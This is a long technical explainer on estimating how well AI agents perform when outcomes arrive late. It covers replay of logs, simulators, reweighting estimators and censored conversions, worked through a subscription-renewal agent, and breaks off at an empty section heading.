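# Simulators and replay of logged data for evaluating agents whose outcomes arrive late

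## Why late outcomes are hard to evaluate, and what replay and simulation do instead

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal, choosing each one based on what has happened so far. The simplest way to evaluate an agent is to let it work and then measure the result, but for many agents the result arrives late. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (Nam, Chandak and Brunskill, 2024) gives the examples of teaching software, which is often judged by a yearly national exam, and medical treatment, which is often judged by survival after five years. By the time the result arrives, the agent may no longer be in use.

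Replay and simulation are the main substitutes for waiting for late outcomes. In a replay, evaluators present recorded situations or events to a new agent and score its responses. A simulator is a program that generates what happens after each action, including events that nobody recorded. Either method can produce a score long before the real outcome is known, but that score is an estimate that depends on assumptions about how the world would have responded to an agent that never acted in it.

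### An agent that has to win renewals

Suppose a subscription company uses an agent to keep its customers. The agent contacts each customer ten times in 90 days, each time picking one of five offers: a discount, a free upgrade, a training session, a call from an adviser, or a plain reminder. On day 90 the customer renews or leaves. The company judges the agent by the share of customers who renew.

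That renewal is a delayed outcome, a result the agent is meant to achieve but that the company can observe only long after the actions that caused it. The horizon is the distance between the first action and that outcome, here 90 days, or ten steps if each decision is a step. A policy is whatever determines the agent's next action from what it has seen so far. It may be a three-line rule ("discount if the customer has not logged in for a week") or a large language model with a long prompt.

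The company has run an older agent for two years and logged what the agent knew about each customer at each contact, which offer it sent, and whether the customer renewed. The older agent's policy is called the logging policy. An engineer now proposes a new agent, the candidate, which has never contacted anyone. Off-policy evaluation means using a log from one policy to estimate how well a different policy would do.

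*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) sets out this task for agents built on language models. Write τ for a whole episode (one customer's 90 days), R(τ) for its score, and π for the candidate's policy. The quantity wanted is

J(π) = E[R(τ)], with τ drawn from the episodes that π would produce.

If R is 1 for a renewal and 0 otherwise, J(π) is the candidate's renewal rate. This rate is hard to estimate from the log because the older agent, not the candidate, produced the logged episodes.

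The example is simplified but plausible. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at a large online marketplace that chooses among five variants of a push notification. The business cares about a later conversion, such as a booking or a subscription, which appears only weeks after the message is sent.

### What waiting costs

A full trial of the renewal agent takes 90 days, so the company can run about four in succession per year. It can test several versions at once in each round, but it can't use what it learns until the next round.

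The models inside such agents are overtaken faster than that. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published data on how long each model has led its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days. Between February 2024, when it lost the top place, and June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks each. Only o1 and o1-mini led for more than 90 days. A company that started its trial with the best model available would therefore usually finish it with one that another model had overtaken. Epoch AI counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, including some rises within the margin of error. A stricter count would moderately lengthen several of the leads, but they would still usually be shorter than the trial.

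Careful tests of long-term effects can take even longer. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) studies a dispatching algorithm that reduces delays on a food-delivery platform. Its benchmark for the long-term effect on customer value is a 17-week experiment, in which the effect averaged +5.82 percent over weeks 14 to 17 (interval 4.99 to 6.65). A platform running such experiments one after another could complete about three a year. Even this experiment measured only the direct effect on the users in it, and not any market-wide effects that occur when better service raises demand.

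Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) note in *FutureSim* that live deployments of agents are slow and expensive, can raise safety concerns, and cannot be repeated exactly with another model. With renewals, a poor candidate loses real customers for three months before the figures arrive, and a candidate tested in spring faces a different market from one tested in autumn.

### Delay, length and rarity

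The term "long-term outcomes" often covers three separate difficulties: the outcome comes late, many actions precede it, or it rarely happens. Each needs a different remedy, and it helps to study each in cases where the other two are absent.

Delay slows evaluation even when it is clear what caused an outcome. For example, a company might send each customer one letter, chosen at random, and learn a year later who renewed. Because each customer gets only one letter and the choice is random, the company can tell what caused what, but it has to wait a year whether it sends a hundred letters or ten thousand. Old records avoid this wait because their outcomes are already known.

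A long chain of actions is hard to evaluate even when the whole episode lasts an hour. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) measured this in language-model agents whose only feedback is sparse. The study examined a critic, a model that learns to estimate the final return from a partly finished episode, and tested whether it could rank pairs of alternative actions correctly. The correct ranking was based on the average result of runs continued from each action. The study sorted the unfinished episodes into three equal groups by the number of steps remaining. The critic's accuracy fell as that number rose, and approached chance in the group farthest from the end. The renewal agent has only ten contacts, but a choice of five offers at each one already allows 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible sequences, not counting the customer's replies.

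Rare outcomes are hard to evaluate because they require large samples. A common rule of thumb for a trial with two equal groups is that each group needs 16 times the variance, divided by the square of the smallest difference the trial should detect. Telling a renewal rate of 50 percent from one of 55 percent therefore takes about 1,600 customers in each group. If one customer in 1,000 makes a formal complaint, detecting the same 10 percent relative rise, to 1.1 in 1,000, takes about 1.6 million in each group. Rarity is a problem even when outcomes appear immediately. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) studies misbehaviour that is visible at once in a model's reply, but still puts the limit of its method at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has roughly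 one chance in ten of containing a single case.

The renewal agent is hard to evaluate because its outcomes arrive late and depend on a long chain of contacts, and hardly at all because they are rare. A fast simulator removes the wait. It helps less with the chain, because a small error in how simulated customers react to the first offer carries over into the second contact and every later one. A simulator can also produce a million rare outcomes overnight, but how often they occur depends on the assumptions its builders made, and checking that frequency requires real cases, which are scarce.

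### What a log leaves out

The older agent sent a customer a discount on day 30, and she renewed. No log could record whether she would have renewed after a plain reminder, because she received only the discount. The counterfactual outcome is what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action, and it is missing for every decision in the log.

Averaging over many customers does not fill the gap by itself. Reduce the example for a moment to a single choice, discount or no discount, with 1,000 customers. Half are loyal, and 90 percent of them renew whatever they receive. The other half are wavering: 30 percent renew without a discount and 50 percent with one. Discounts for everybody would bring 700 renewals, and discounts for nobody 600. The older agent, sensibly enough, sent most of its discounts to people who seemed about to leave, 400 of them to wavering customers and 100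 to loyal ones. The log then contains these totals:

- with a discount, 200 wavering and 90 loyal customers renewed, which is 290 of 500, or 58 percent;
- without one, 30 wavering and 360 loyal customers renewed, which is 390 of 500, or 78 percent.

Discounts would produce 100 extra renewals per thousand customers, but anyone who compares 58 with 78 will conclude that they make customers leave.

The evaluator can correct this error if the log also records what the older agent saw. Within the loyal group the two rates are equal, and within the wavering group the discount's rate is 20 points higher. The evaluator can also correct it if the log records each action's propensity, the probability with which the logging policy chose it (here 0.8 for a discount to a wavering customer and 0.2 for a discount to a loyal one). For this reason Lee and colleagues require a log in which messages were chosen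 at random with known probabilities. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* addresses a harder setting, where the evaluator does not know the logging policy, which may be a mixture of several language-model configurations.

Corrections of this kind work only if the log contains the actions the candidate would take, in the situations where it would take them. Evaluators call this condition overlap. If the candidate can make a sixth offer that the older agent never had, no log entry shows how customers respond to it. Nam and colleagues point out that the standard methods assume overlap and typically perform poorly when a new policy introduces new actions.

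Even when both agents choose from the same five offers, overlap shrinks with each additional decision. Suppose the older agent picked offers uniformly at random and the candidate is deterministic. They then agree on about one decision in five, and on all ten decisions for about one customer in 9.8 million. A log of a million customers therefore most likely contains no complete history that the candidate would have produced.

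The log also stops showing the situations the candidate would have faced once the two agents disagree. Suppose the older agent sent a customer a discount on day 10, when the candidate would have offered training. The entry for day 20 then describes a customer who has received a discount. A run in which an agent's own actions determine the situations it meets next is called a rollout, and the log contains only the older agent's rollouts.

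### How much of the past to keep

Evaluators can deal with the missing counterfactuals in several ways, which differ mainly in how much of the record they change. Reweighting leaves the whole record unchanged and gives more weight to logged outcomes that followed actions the candidate would have been likely to take.

Another approach is to run the candidate on real customers for perhaps three weeks, then predict their outcomes at day 90 using older, complete histories. Nam and colleagues cite earlier work on lithium-ion batteries in which such predictions shortened tests of charging conditions from 500 days to 16. They also warn that early signals can mislead. For example, reminders to exercise can increase activity at first but cause more people to drop out later.

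A replay in time order gives the agent the recorded events, unchanged, in the order they happened. Goel and colleagues fed agents real news articles day by day for the first three months of 2026 and asked them to forecast what would happen next. A forecast does not alter the news, so the recorded events remain the right ones whatever the agent does. An environment whose course does not depend on the agent is called an exogenous world. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same idea for agents that watch news, markets and social media for weeks, where events continue whether or not the agent is looking. The renewal agent's world is only partly exogenous. Public holidays and competitors' prices would have been much the same under the candidate, but the customer's mood on day 40 would have been different because it depends on the offer made on day 30.

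An evaluator can keep a logged conversation up to a chosen point and replace only what comes next. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's reply and has the candidate model write a new one. An evaluator could do the same with renewals by giving the candidate a customer's record up to the fifth contact and checking the offer it makes. This would catch an unlawful or absurd offer, but it would not show whether the customer would renew, because the customer never sees the offer.

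Simulation relies less on real data than replay does. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has an agent run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days and grades it on the cash left at the end. Explicit rules written by the researchers generate almost everything that happens, including customers leaving long after a bad decision. The evaluation can therefore follow the agent's own decisions through to a late outcome, but only in an invented world.

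| Method | Held as recorded | Generated anew | What the evaluator must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting a log | Situations, actions and final outcomes | Only the weights | Overlap between the two policies; propensities that are known or possible to estimate |
| Predicting from early signals | Complete histories under earlier policies | A short real run of the candidate, and a forecast of its final outcome | The early signals predict the late outcome for the candidate as they did for earlier policies |
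| Replaying events in time order | The events and their dates | The candidate's actions | The actions would not have changed the events; no later information reaches the agent |
| Replaying conversations | The conversation up to a chosen point | The candidate's next reply, and sometimes the results of its tools | The candidate would meet similar conversations; a grader can judge the reply without the sequel |
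| Simulating consequences | At most a starting state and the data behind the rules | Every action and every consequence, up to the final outcome | The simulated world reacts to new actions as the real one would |

How far a score can be trusted depends on the last column. Fidelity is how closely a replay or simulator reproduces what would really have happened, and it is always relative to a particular question. If a simulator of the renewal business put every agent's renewal rate ten points too high, the finance department could not use it to plan a budget, but an engineer could still use it to find out which of two agents is better. If it instead exaggerated the effect of discounts, the engineer's answer might be wrong too, even if the average renewal rate matched last year's books exactly.

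## Scoring a new agent by reweighting logged outcomes

Reweighting scores a new agent using the logged outcomes of actions that the agent might also have chosen, so it needs no new customers or simulator.

### Keeping the events on which both agents agree

*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes the simplest version, developed for a panel on Yahoo's front page where an algorithm picks one news article to feature for each visitor. The evaluator goes through the log event by event and gives the candidate the same information the logging policy had. It keeps the event if the candidate picks the logged action and discards it otherwise. The score is the average outcome of the events kept.

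Suppose the renewal agent contacts each customer once, and the older agent chose among the five offers at random for 1,000 customers. Each customer had a one in five chance of receiving the offer the candidate would have made, so about 200 customers match. If 60 of them renewed, the candidate's estimated renewal rate is 30 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 24 to 36 percent.

The 200 are a fair sample because chance alone decided who was included. Li and colleagues proved this for a logging policy that picks uniformly among K actions, provided the events are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. The kept events then have the same distribution as the events the candidate would have met in live use. However, the evaluator needs an average of K logged events for each one it keeps.

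The researchers could compare their estimates with real results, which is unusual in this field. Their log held about 40 million events from ten days in November 2009, during which Yahoo showed some visitors random articles from a pool of about 20. Over the same days, a working algorithm chose articles for a separate group of visitors. The estimated click rates were very close to the real ones on each day, and also for individual articles with more than 20,000 views. The live group kept seeing the same winning article, and people may click less on an article they have already seen, so the researchers counted repeated views by one visitor as a single view. Earlier actions could therefore affect later responses even in this setting, and the results of an agent that contacts each customer ten times depend on that effect.

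### Weighting by propensity

Few companies choose their actions uniformly at random. Inverse propensity weighting works with any known probabilities, as long as none of the actions the candidate would take has a probability of zero. Write x for what the agent saw, a for the logged action, R for the outcome, π for the candidate's policy and μ for the logging policy. Each of the n logged outcomes gets the weight

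w = π(a | x) / μ(a | x),

and the estimate is

Ĵ = (1/n) Σ wᵢRᵢ.

In the example above, a matching customer has weight 1/0.2 = 5 and everyone else has weight 0. The estimate is 60 × 5 / 1,000, which is again 30 percent.

Weighting also corrects for the bias in the discount log described earlier. To estimate how many customers would renew if everyone got a discount, the evaluator divides the 200 renewals among discounted wavering customers by their propensity of 0.8, and the 90 among discounted loyal customers by theirs of 0.2. This gives 250 + 450 = 700 renewals per thousand customers, which is the true figure. If no one got a discount, the estimate uses the 30 renewals among undiscounted wavering customers, whose propensity is 0.2, and the 360 among undiscounted loyal customers, whose propensity is 0.8. This gives 150 + 450 = 600, which is also correct.

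Plain weighting is sensitive to luck in the number of matches. If 210 customers happen to match and 63 renew, matching still gives 30 percent but weighting gives 31.5. The self-normalised form divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

Ĵ = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Here that is 315/1,050, or 30 percent. This form has a small bias that disappears as the log grows. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) found that it tends to be more accurate than the unbiased version.

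The doubly robust estimator adds a predictive model. Let q̂(x, a) be a model's forecast of the outcome for a customer in situation x who receives offer a, and q̂(x, π) its average over the offers the candidate would make. Then

Ĵ = (1/n) Σ [ q̂(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ(Rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ].

Suppose the model forecasts a 35 percent renewal rate for every customer who receives the candidate's offer. That implies 70 renewals among the 200 who match, but 60 occur. The shortfall of 10, multiplied by the weight of 5, is 50 customers per thousand, which lowers the estimate from 35 to 30 percent. With the lucky draw of 210 matches, the estimate is 29.75 percent, closer to 30 than the 31.5 percent from plain weighting. The name means that the estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the model is right. If the model is right, its errors average zero whatever the weights, and if the propensities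 are right, the weighted errors correct the model's bias on average.

Reweighted estimates depend on known propensities, on overlap, and on the absence of hidden causes that influenced both the action and the outcome. Suppose the company in the discount example did not record which customers were wavering, and the evaluator had to estimate the propensities from the log. Half of all customers received a discount, so every weight would be 2. The estimates would be 58 percent with discounts and 78 percent without, the same false comparison that weighting was meant to correct. A larger log would reduce the random error in these estimates but not the bias, and the evaluator could not detect the bias from the log alone.

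If the older agent is a program that stored its own probabilities, this danger disappears, because the stored 0.8 and 0.2 are correct even when the reason for them is missing. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) points out that online shops and music services can log these probabilities easily. But *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) observes that many working systems mix machine learning with hard-coded business logic, and that these mixtures often have no propensity to log.

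### What ten contacts do to the weights

For a whole episode τ the weight is a product over the contacts, with hₜ standing for everything the agent has seen up to contact t:

w(τ) = Π π(aₜ | hₜ) / μ(aₜ | hₜ), for t = 1 to 10.

The probabilities of customers' responses cancel out of this formula because they are the same under both policies once the history and the action are fixed. The evaluator therefore doesn't need a model of how customers react, which is a major advantage of weighting.

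The problem is the size of the product. With a random older agent and a deterministic candidate, a million customers yield only about 0.1 full matches on average, so the estimated renewal rate is usually zero. If one customer does match and renews, that customer's weight of 5¹⁰ makes the estimate 977 percent. The method is still unbiased, because the estimates would average out to the correct rate over endlessly many such logs, but the company has only one log. Self-normalising keeps the estimate between 0 and 100 percent, but with a single match the estimate is just that customer's outcome. The company would need about two billion customers to collect 200 full matches.

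Less extreme candidates fare better, though the growth is still exponential. Suppose the candidate picks a favourite offer with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.15. The mean square of the weight, which largely determines the variance, is then 1.25 per contact instead of 5. Over ten contacts it reaches 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3, and over fifty contacts about 70,000. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size,

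n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which is roughly the number of direct observations that would be equally informative. For this candidate, a log of a million customers is worth about 107,000 observations after ten contacts and about 14 after fifty.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) named the problem and cites proofs that, in the worst case, any estimator's error must grow exponentially with the number of steps. No estimator can therefore remove the problem in general, and every fix relies on an assumption that rules out the worst case.

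### Repairs, and what each assumes

The simplest fix is to weight each reward only by the actions that came before it. If customers paid something after every contact, the payment after the third could depend on the first three offers but not on later ones, so its weight would need three ratios instead of ten. These per-step weights lower the variance without changing the expected value, and they assume only that later actions don't affect earlier rewards. They don't help when the only reward comes at the end. The renewal agent's reward comes after all ten offers, so its weight is still the product of all ten ratios.

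Liu and colleagues proposed state-visitation weights, which compare how often the two policies lead customers to a situation, regardless of the path taken. Suppose that by the tenth contact every customer is either engaged or drifting. In a log of a million customers, 400,000 are engaged and 600,000 are drifting, whereas the candidate would have produced the reverse. The candidate's tenth offer is a training session for everyone, which one fifth of each logged group received. Of those who received it, 40,000 of 80,000 engaged customers renewed, as did 24,000 of 120,000 drifting ones. Each engaged customer who received the training has weight (0.6/0.4) × 5 = 7.5, and each drifting one has weight (0.4/0.6) × 5 = 3.33. The estimated renewal rate is (40,000 × 7.5 + 24,000 × 3.33) / 1,000,000, or 38 percent. This estimate uses data from 200,000 customers, whereas matching on all ten offers would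 leave an expected 0.1 customers.

The evaluator must first work out how many engaged customers the candidate would have produced, which here is 600,000. With two groups, the evaluator can count how often each offer moved people from one group to the other, then use those rates to project the groups forward under the candidate's offers. Counting fails when there are many situations, so Liu and colleagues train a function to satisfy a balance condition: the weight of a situation must equal the average weight of the logged situations that led into it, each multiplied by the action ratio. They developed the method for tasks that never end, but the same reasoning applies to an episode of ten contacts, which needs a separate set of weights for each contact.

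The paper illustrates this with points arranged in a circle. One policy usually steps clockwise and the other usually steps counterclockwise. Their paths soon have almost nothing in common, but both policies spend equal time at every point, so the correct weight is the ratio of their probabilities for a single step, however long the walk lasts.

In exchange, the description of the situation must include everything in the past that affects the future. If a drifting customer who has already had three discounts responds differently from one who has had none, the 38 percent is wrong. The older agent must also have reached every situation the candidate would reach. In a simulated taxi task with 2,000 possible situations, the method was almost as accurate as running the candidate itself, and it improved with longer episodes while ordinary weights got worse. That test favoured the method because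 the description of the taxi's situation was complete and the log came from a policy closely related to the candidate, built from versions of one learner after 950 and 1,000 rounds of training.

Fitted Q evaluation drops the weights and works backwards from the outcome. Let Q(x, a) be the chance of renewal for a customer in situation x who receives offer a now and the candidate's offers from then on. At the tenth contact a model can learn Q directly from the logged renewals. With the figures above, a training session is worth 50 percent for an engaged customer and 20 percent for a drifting one. At the ninth contact the model learns to predict the value of the situation the customer reached next. If 30 percent of drifting customers who got a call were engaged by the tenth contact, the call is worth 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 20 = 29 percent. The evaluator repeats this back to the first contact, each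 time fitting the model to

yₜ = rₜ + Σₐ π(a | xₜ₊₁) Q̂(xₜ₊₁, a),

where rₜ is the reward at that contact, here zero until the last. The average of Q̂ over the candidate's first offers is the estimate.

Every regression uses the whole log, and the variance no longer multiplies from step to step. But the situation must again capture everything that matters, and the model must be accurate for offers that the older agent seldom made. Where the model has to extrapolate, its error at the ninth contact becomes part of the target for the eighth, and so on back to the first. An evaluator can use Q̂ inside a doubly robust estimator to correct such errors with logged outcomes, but the correction uses the cumulative weights, which reintroduces their variance.

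### How the estimators compare in tests

Voloshin and colleagues tested 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, ranging from small graphs with two-step episodes to the Atari game Enduro with 1,000-step episodes. They obtained each candidate's true value from 10,000 runs and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. No estimator was best in every condition. They also counted how often each estimator came within 10 percent of the best result. MAGIC blends weighting with a predictive model, and its version built on fitted Q evaluation came within that margin most often, in 30.0 percent of conditions. Fitted Q evaluation alone did so in 23.7 percent, state-visitation weights in 19.0 percent, and the best pure weighting method in 4.7 percent.

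The reasons for failure are more useful than the ranking. When the horizon was short and the policies were similar, lengthening the episodes made the estimates ten times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made them a hundred times less accurate. This fits the arithmetic above, where raising the weight factor from 1.25 to 5 mattered far more than adding a few contacts. Methods that kept some weighting clearly beat those that relied on a model alone when part of the situation was hidden from the estimators, but the model-only methods did better when the propensities had to be estimated and the estimates were poor. In Enduro, none of the model-based or regression methods convincingly beat the crude assumption that the candidate was exactly as good as the old policy.

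Fu and colleagues built a larger benchmark, DOPE, from simulated robot and navigation tasks with 10 to 96 candidate policies each. They withheld the propensities so that methods which need them had to estimate them. Besides the error in the estimated value, they measured rank correlation, which shows how well an estimator orders the candidates, and regret, which is how much worse its top-ranked policy performs than the true best. Regret matters most to a company choosing among renewal agents. By early 2025 the best results on DOPE came from a learned model of the environment, according to *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025).

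Such rankings depend on how a benchmark's designers chose the candidates. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* used more varied candidates than DOPE and added randomness to their actions, which increases overlap. Per-step weighting and doubly robust estimates were more accurate than they had been in DOPE. All these benchmarks measured a candidate's true performance by running it in a simulator. They show how the accuracy of estimators changes with the distance between policies and with episode length, but they show much less about the effect of hidden causes, which are most common where people made the logged decisions.

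### Sepsis treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors in intensive care adjust its treatment many times before the patient recovers or dies. In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published the "AI Clinician", a treatment policy learned from hospital records, and claimed in the paper's title that it had learned optimal treatment strategies. They estimated from the records that it would do better than the doctors had. A later paper posed that claim as a question in its title. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) cites both papers and proposes a method for involving clinicians in the design of such studies.

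Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain that evaluations of this kind can mislead, partly because the effective sample size can be small. Suppose a deterministic policy agrees with the doctors on 80 percent of decisions. Over twenty decisions, it agrees on every one for about 1.2 percent of patients, so the estimate for a thousand patients rests on about twelve. Those twelve may also be unusual, for example because their treatment was so straightforward that any policy would have agreed with the doctors.

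The other concern is confounding, where a hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome. For example, a doctor may raise a dose because a patient is getting worse in ways the database doesn't record. High doses are then associated with death in the data, so a policy that avoids them looks better than it is.

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes how Oberst and Sontag showed the effect in a sepsis simulator, where they could test a policy by running it, unlike in a hospital. They hid the patients' glucose level and whether they had diabetes, learned a treatment policy from the remaining data, and evaluated it with self-normalised weighting and with a learned model of the disease. Both estimates were optimistic, and the policy performed poorly when they used it to treat simulated patients. The simulator was simple, and the experiment doesn't measure how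 large the error would be in a real hospital. But it shows that two estimators can agree and both be wrong, because they share the same gap in the data.

### Agents that act by writing text

An agent that picks one of five offers often repeats its actions, but an agent that writes its own messages almost never does. Two emails may make the same offer in different words, and they count as different actions if they are compared as strings of text. Matching the new agent's messages to the logged ones would therefore keep almost none of the logged data.

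A logged message still has a weight, because a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word), and the probability of a message is the product of its token probabilities. The horizon is then effectively the number of tokens. If the candidate is on average 2 percent less likely than the older agent to choose each token, a logged message of 500 tokens has a weight of 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Ten such messages together have a weight of about 10⁻⁴⁴.

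Measurements on real agents look similar. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* reports whole-episode likelihood ratios that span roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Its four tasks included web shopping and answering questions from documents. The older and newer agents were often the same model before and after further training, so the ratios can vary this widely even between policies that are not very different.

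The researchers then tested the classical estimators on these agents. For each of five configurations, they made five candidates by replacing 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of an agent's actions with random ones, and they pooled ten candidates in a sixth. They ran every candidate to find the true order. Plain weighting had a mean rank correlation of −0.61, so it tended to put the worst candidates first. Doubly robust estimation averaged −0.15 and fitted Q evaluation +0.10. Self-normalised weighting averaged +0.48, but the researchers attribute its good scores to ties caused by the computer rounding tiny weights to zero. All the weighting methods used the logging model's token probabilities, which evaluators usually lack because a commercial interface hides them or the old model no longer exists.

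The researchers' own method, a learned simulator, had an average correlation of +0.82. Most configurations had only five candidates, so these correlations are rough, and in three of the six configurations the simulator's result could plausibly be chance. Telling an agent from the same agent with random actions mixed in is also easier than telling two competent agents apart, so the classical methods' failure on this easy task is more informative than the simulator's result.

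One way out is to treat messages with similar meanings as the same action. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, do this for single replies. They start from n old replies with human scores g and N fresh replies from the candidate without human scores. A language model acting as judge gives every reply a provisional score ĝ. Their estimate is

Ĵ = (1/N) Σⱼ ĝ(candidate's reply j) + Σᵢ vᵢ (gᵢ − ĝ(old reply i)).

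The method uses the doubly robust estimator but replaces the likelihood ratios with weights v, which can be computed without token probabilities. It maps each prompt and reply to a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together, then chooses the weights that minimize the total distance between the weighted old replies and the candidate's replies. In the basic version, each of the candidate's replies adds 1/N to the weight of the nearest old reply.

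In a synthetic test with 1,000 scored and 2,000 unscored samples, the ordinary likelihood ratios were so close to zero that the doubly robust correction had almost no effect, and the estimate depended almost entirely on a deliberately faulty predictor. The weights based on meaning gave the smallest error. Xiang and colleagues also report better results than the alternatives on real language-model evaluations. However, the method assumes that the judge makes similar mistakes on replies that lie close together in the space of meanings. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* points out that two texts that differ only by a "not" can be neighbours in such a space and have entirely different consequences. "We can keep your old price" and "we cannot keep your old price" could be such a pair. The human scores here also concern the reply itself. If the outcome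 were a renewal after ten exchanges, the weights would again have to be multiplied together, although they would now be based on meanings instead of words.

A company can also design the agent to choose a category of offer first, with a recorded probability, and then write the message. The log then has five actions again, as in the notification system that Lee and colleagues studied. The evaluator must assume that a new agent's wording would not change how customers respond to each category, which is doubtful if the company wants the new agent for its better wording.

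### Agents that keep learning

The estimators so far assume a fixed policy with a single value J(π). An agent that adjusts itself as results come in has no such value, because its performance in the sixth month depends on what happened in the first five. Evaluating such an agent requires a simulated learning history, meaning a sequence of decisions, outcomes and adjustments that it could have gone through in live use.

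Matching can supply a history for an agent that learns as it runs. Whenever the agent picks the logged action, the evaluator reveals the outcome and lets the agent learn from it. When the agent picks another action, the evaluator skips the event and leaves the agent unchanged. Li and colleagues proved that, with a uniformly random log, every possible history has the same probability under this procedure as in live use. A million logged customers with one contact each would give the renewal agent a history of about 200,000 decisions.

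A single replay run may still give a poor estimate of an agent's expected performance. Li and colleagues describe an algorithm whose first visitor determines, with equal probability, whether it always shows an article that everyone clicks or one that nobody clicks. Its expected click rate is 50 percent, but every run gives 0 or 100 percent, however long the log. Evaluators can address this by repeating the replay on different samples of the log. When three practical learning algorithms were each run 100 times on random halves of more than four million visits, the results varied little, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 percent of the mean for one and below 1.5 percent for the other two.

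The researchers also compared learners offline and live. Yahoo's editors sometimes forced an article onto the page under rules that the log did not record, so the absolute click rates offline and live differed by a factor that changed from day to day. The factor was nearly the same for two simple learners over 16 days in 2009, with a slope of 1.019 when the researchers plotted one learner's factor against the other's. For a more personalised learner over 18 days in 2010, the slope was 1.113. An offline comparison could therefore be off by about a tenth, enough to reverse the order of two learners whose real difference is smaller.

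With several contacts per customer, whole logged episodes almost never match the new agent's actions, so a learning agent would get too little data. Mandel and colleagues proposed in 2016 to build the history from single steps. The evaluator sorts the logged steps into queues, one for each combination of situation and action. When the agent acts, it receives the next unused result from the matching queue, and the run ends when it needs a result from an empty queue. This method again requires a description of the situation that includes everything important, and agents that favour rare actions run out of data first.

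Yahoo's clicks arrived within moments, but a renewal arrives up to 90 days after the offer. If the evaluator reveals each renewal as soon as the agent has acted, the agent learns from results it could not yet have had. At 1,000 new customers a day, a live agent would make offers to about 90,000 people before it learned whether the first of them had renewed. The evaluator therefore has to track the date during the replay and release each outcome only on the date it became known.

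## Incomplete logs and early signals of the final outcome

All the estimators so far need each logged customer's final outcome, which a log often lacks for the most recent customers. A customer who received an offer yesterday and has bought nothing may still buy next week. Her outcome is censored, meaning that the log closed before it was known. Evaluators can estimate how many purchases are still to come, or predict the final outcome from an earlier signal.

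### Outcomes still to come

Suppose the subscription company also uses agents to sell an annual plan. An agent sends each customer one message, and those who buy the plan take ten days on average. The old agent finished its work last year, and 10 percent of its customers bought. A new agent wrote to its customers ten days ago, and 7.6 percent of them have bought so far. The new agent looks worse than the old one, but 12 percent of its customers will eventually buy.

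Online advertisers have the same difficulty, because a purchase can follow an advert by up to a month. In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), Chapelle combined a model of whether a customer will buy with a second model of how long buyers take. Let p be the share of customers who eventually buy, and let their delays follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, so that the average delay is 1/λ. The probability that a customer has not bought by elapsed time e is then

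1 − p + p·exp(−λe).

The term 1 − p covers customers who will never buy, and the rest covers those who will buy later. With an average delay of ten days, λ is 0.1, and 63.2 percent of eventual purchases happen by day 10. The new agent's eventual purchase rate is 12 percent, and 63.2 percent of that is the 7.6 percent in the log.

The evaluator estimates p and λ by finding the values that make the whole log most probable. A customer who bought after d days contributes a factor of pλ·exp(−λd) to that probability, and one who has not bought after e days contributes the expression above. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains that Chapelle's version predicts p for each customer with a logistic regression, and that the delay model is not needed after fitting.

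The fitted model also gives the chance that a customer who has not bought yet will still buy. For the new agent, this chance is 11 percent after one day, 4.8 percent after ten days and 0.7 percent after thirty. Counting all these customers as lost sales is therefore a serious mistake after one day but a minor one after a month.

A low purchase rate and a long delay before purchase can look the same in very early data. For example, an agent that eventually sells to 12 percent of its customers, with an average delay of ten days, has sold to about 2.2 percent of them after two days. An agent that eventually sells to 24 percent, with an average delay of 21 days, has sold to about the same share by then.

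The exponential shape of the delays is a further assumption. *Display advertising* (2017) notes that nobody knew how Chapelle's estimator performs when delays have another distribution. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (2021) reports that delays differ between advertisers, have long tails, often fit no standard formula and can change over time. Suppose half the buyers take two days on average and the other half take 18. The overall average is still ten days, but 71 percent of purchases arrive by day 10. An evaluator who assumes 63.2 percent will estimate the new agent's rate at 13.5 percent instead of 12. The model in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) learns the shape of the delays from the data, and it predicted conversions better than the exponential model on a real dataset.

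### Waiting windows and weights

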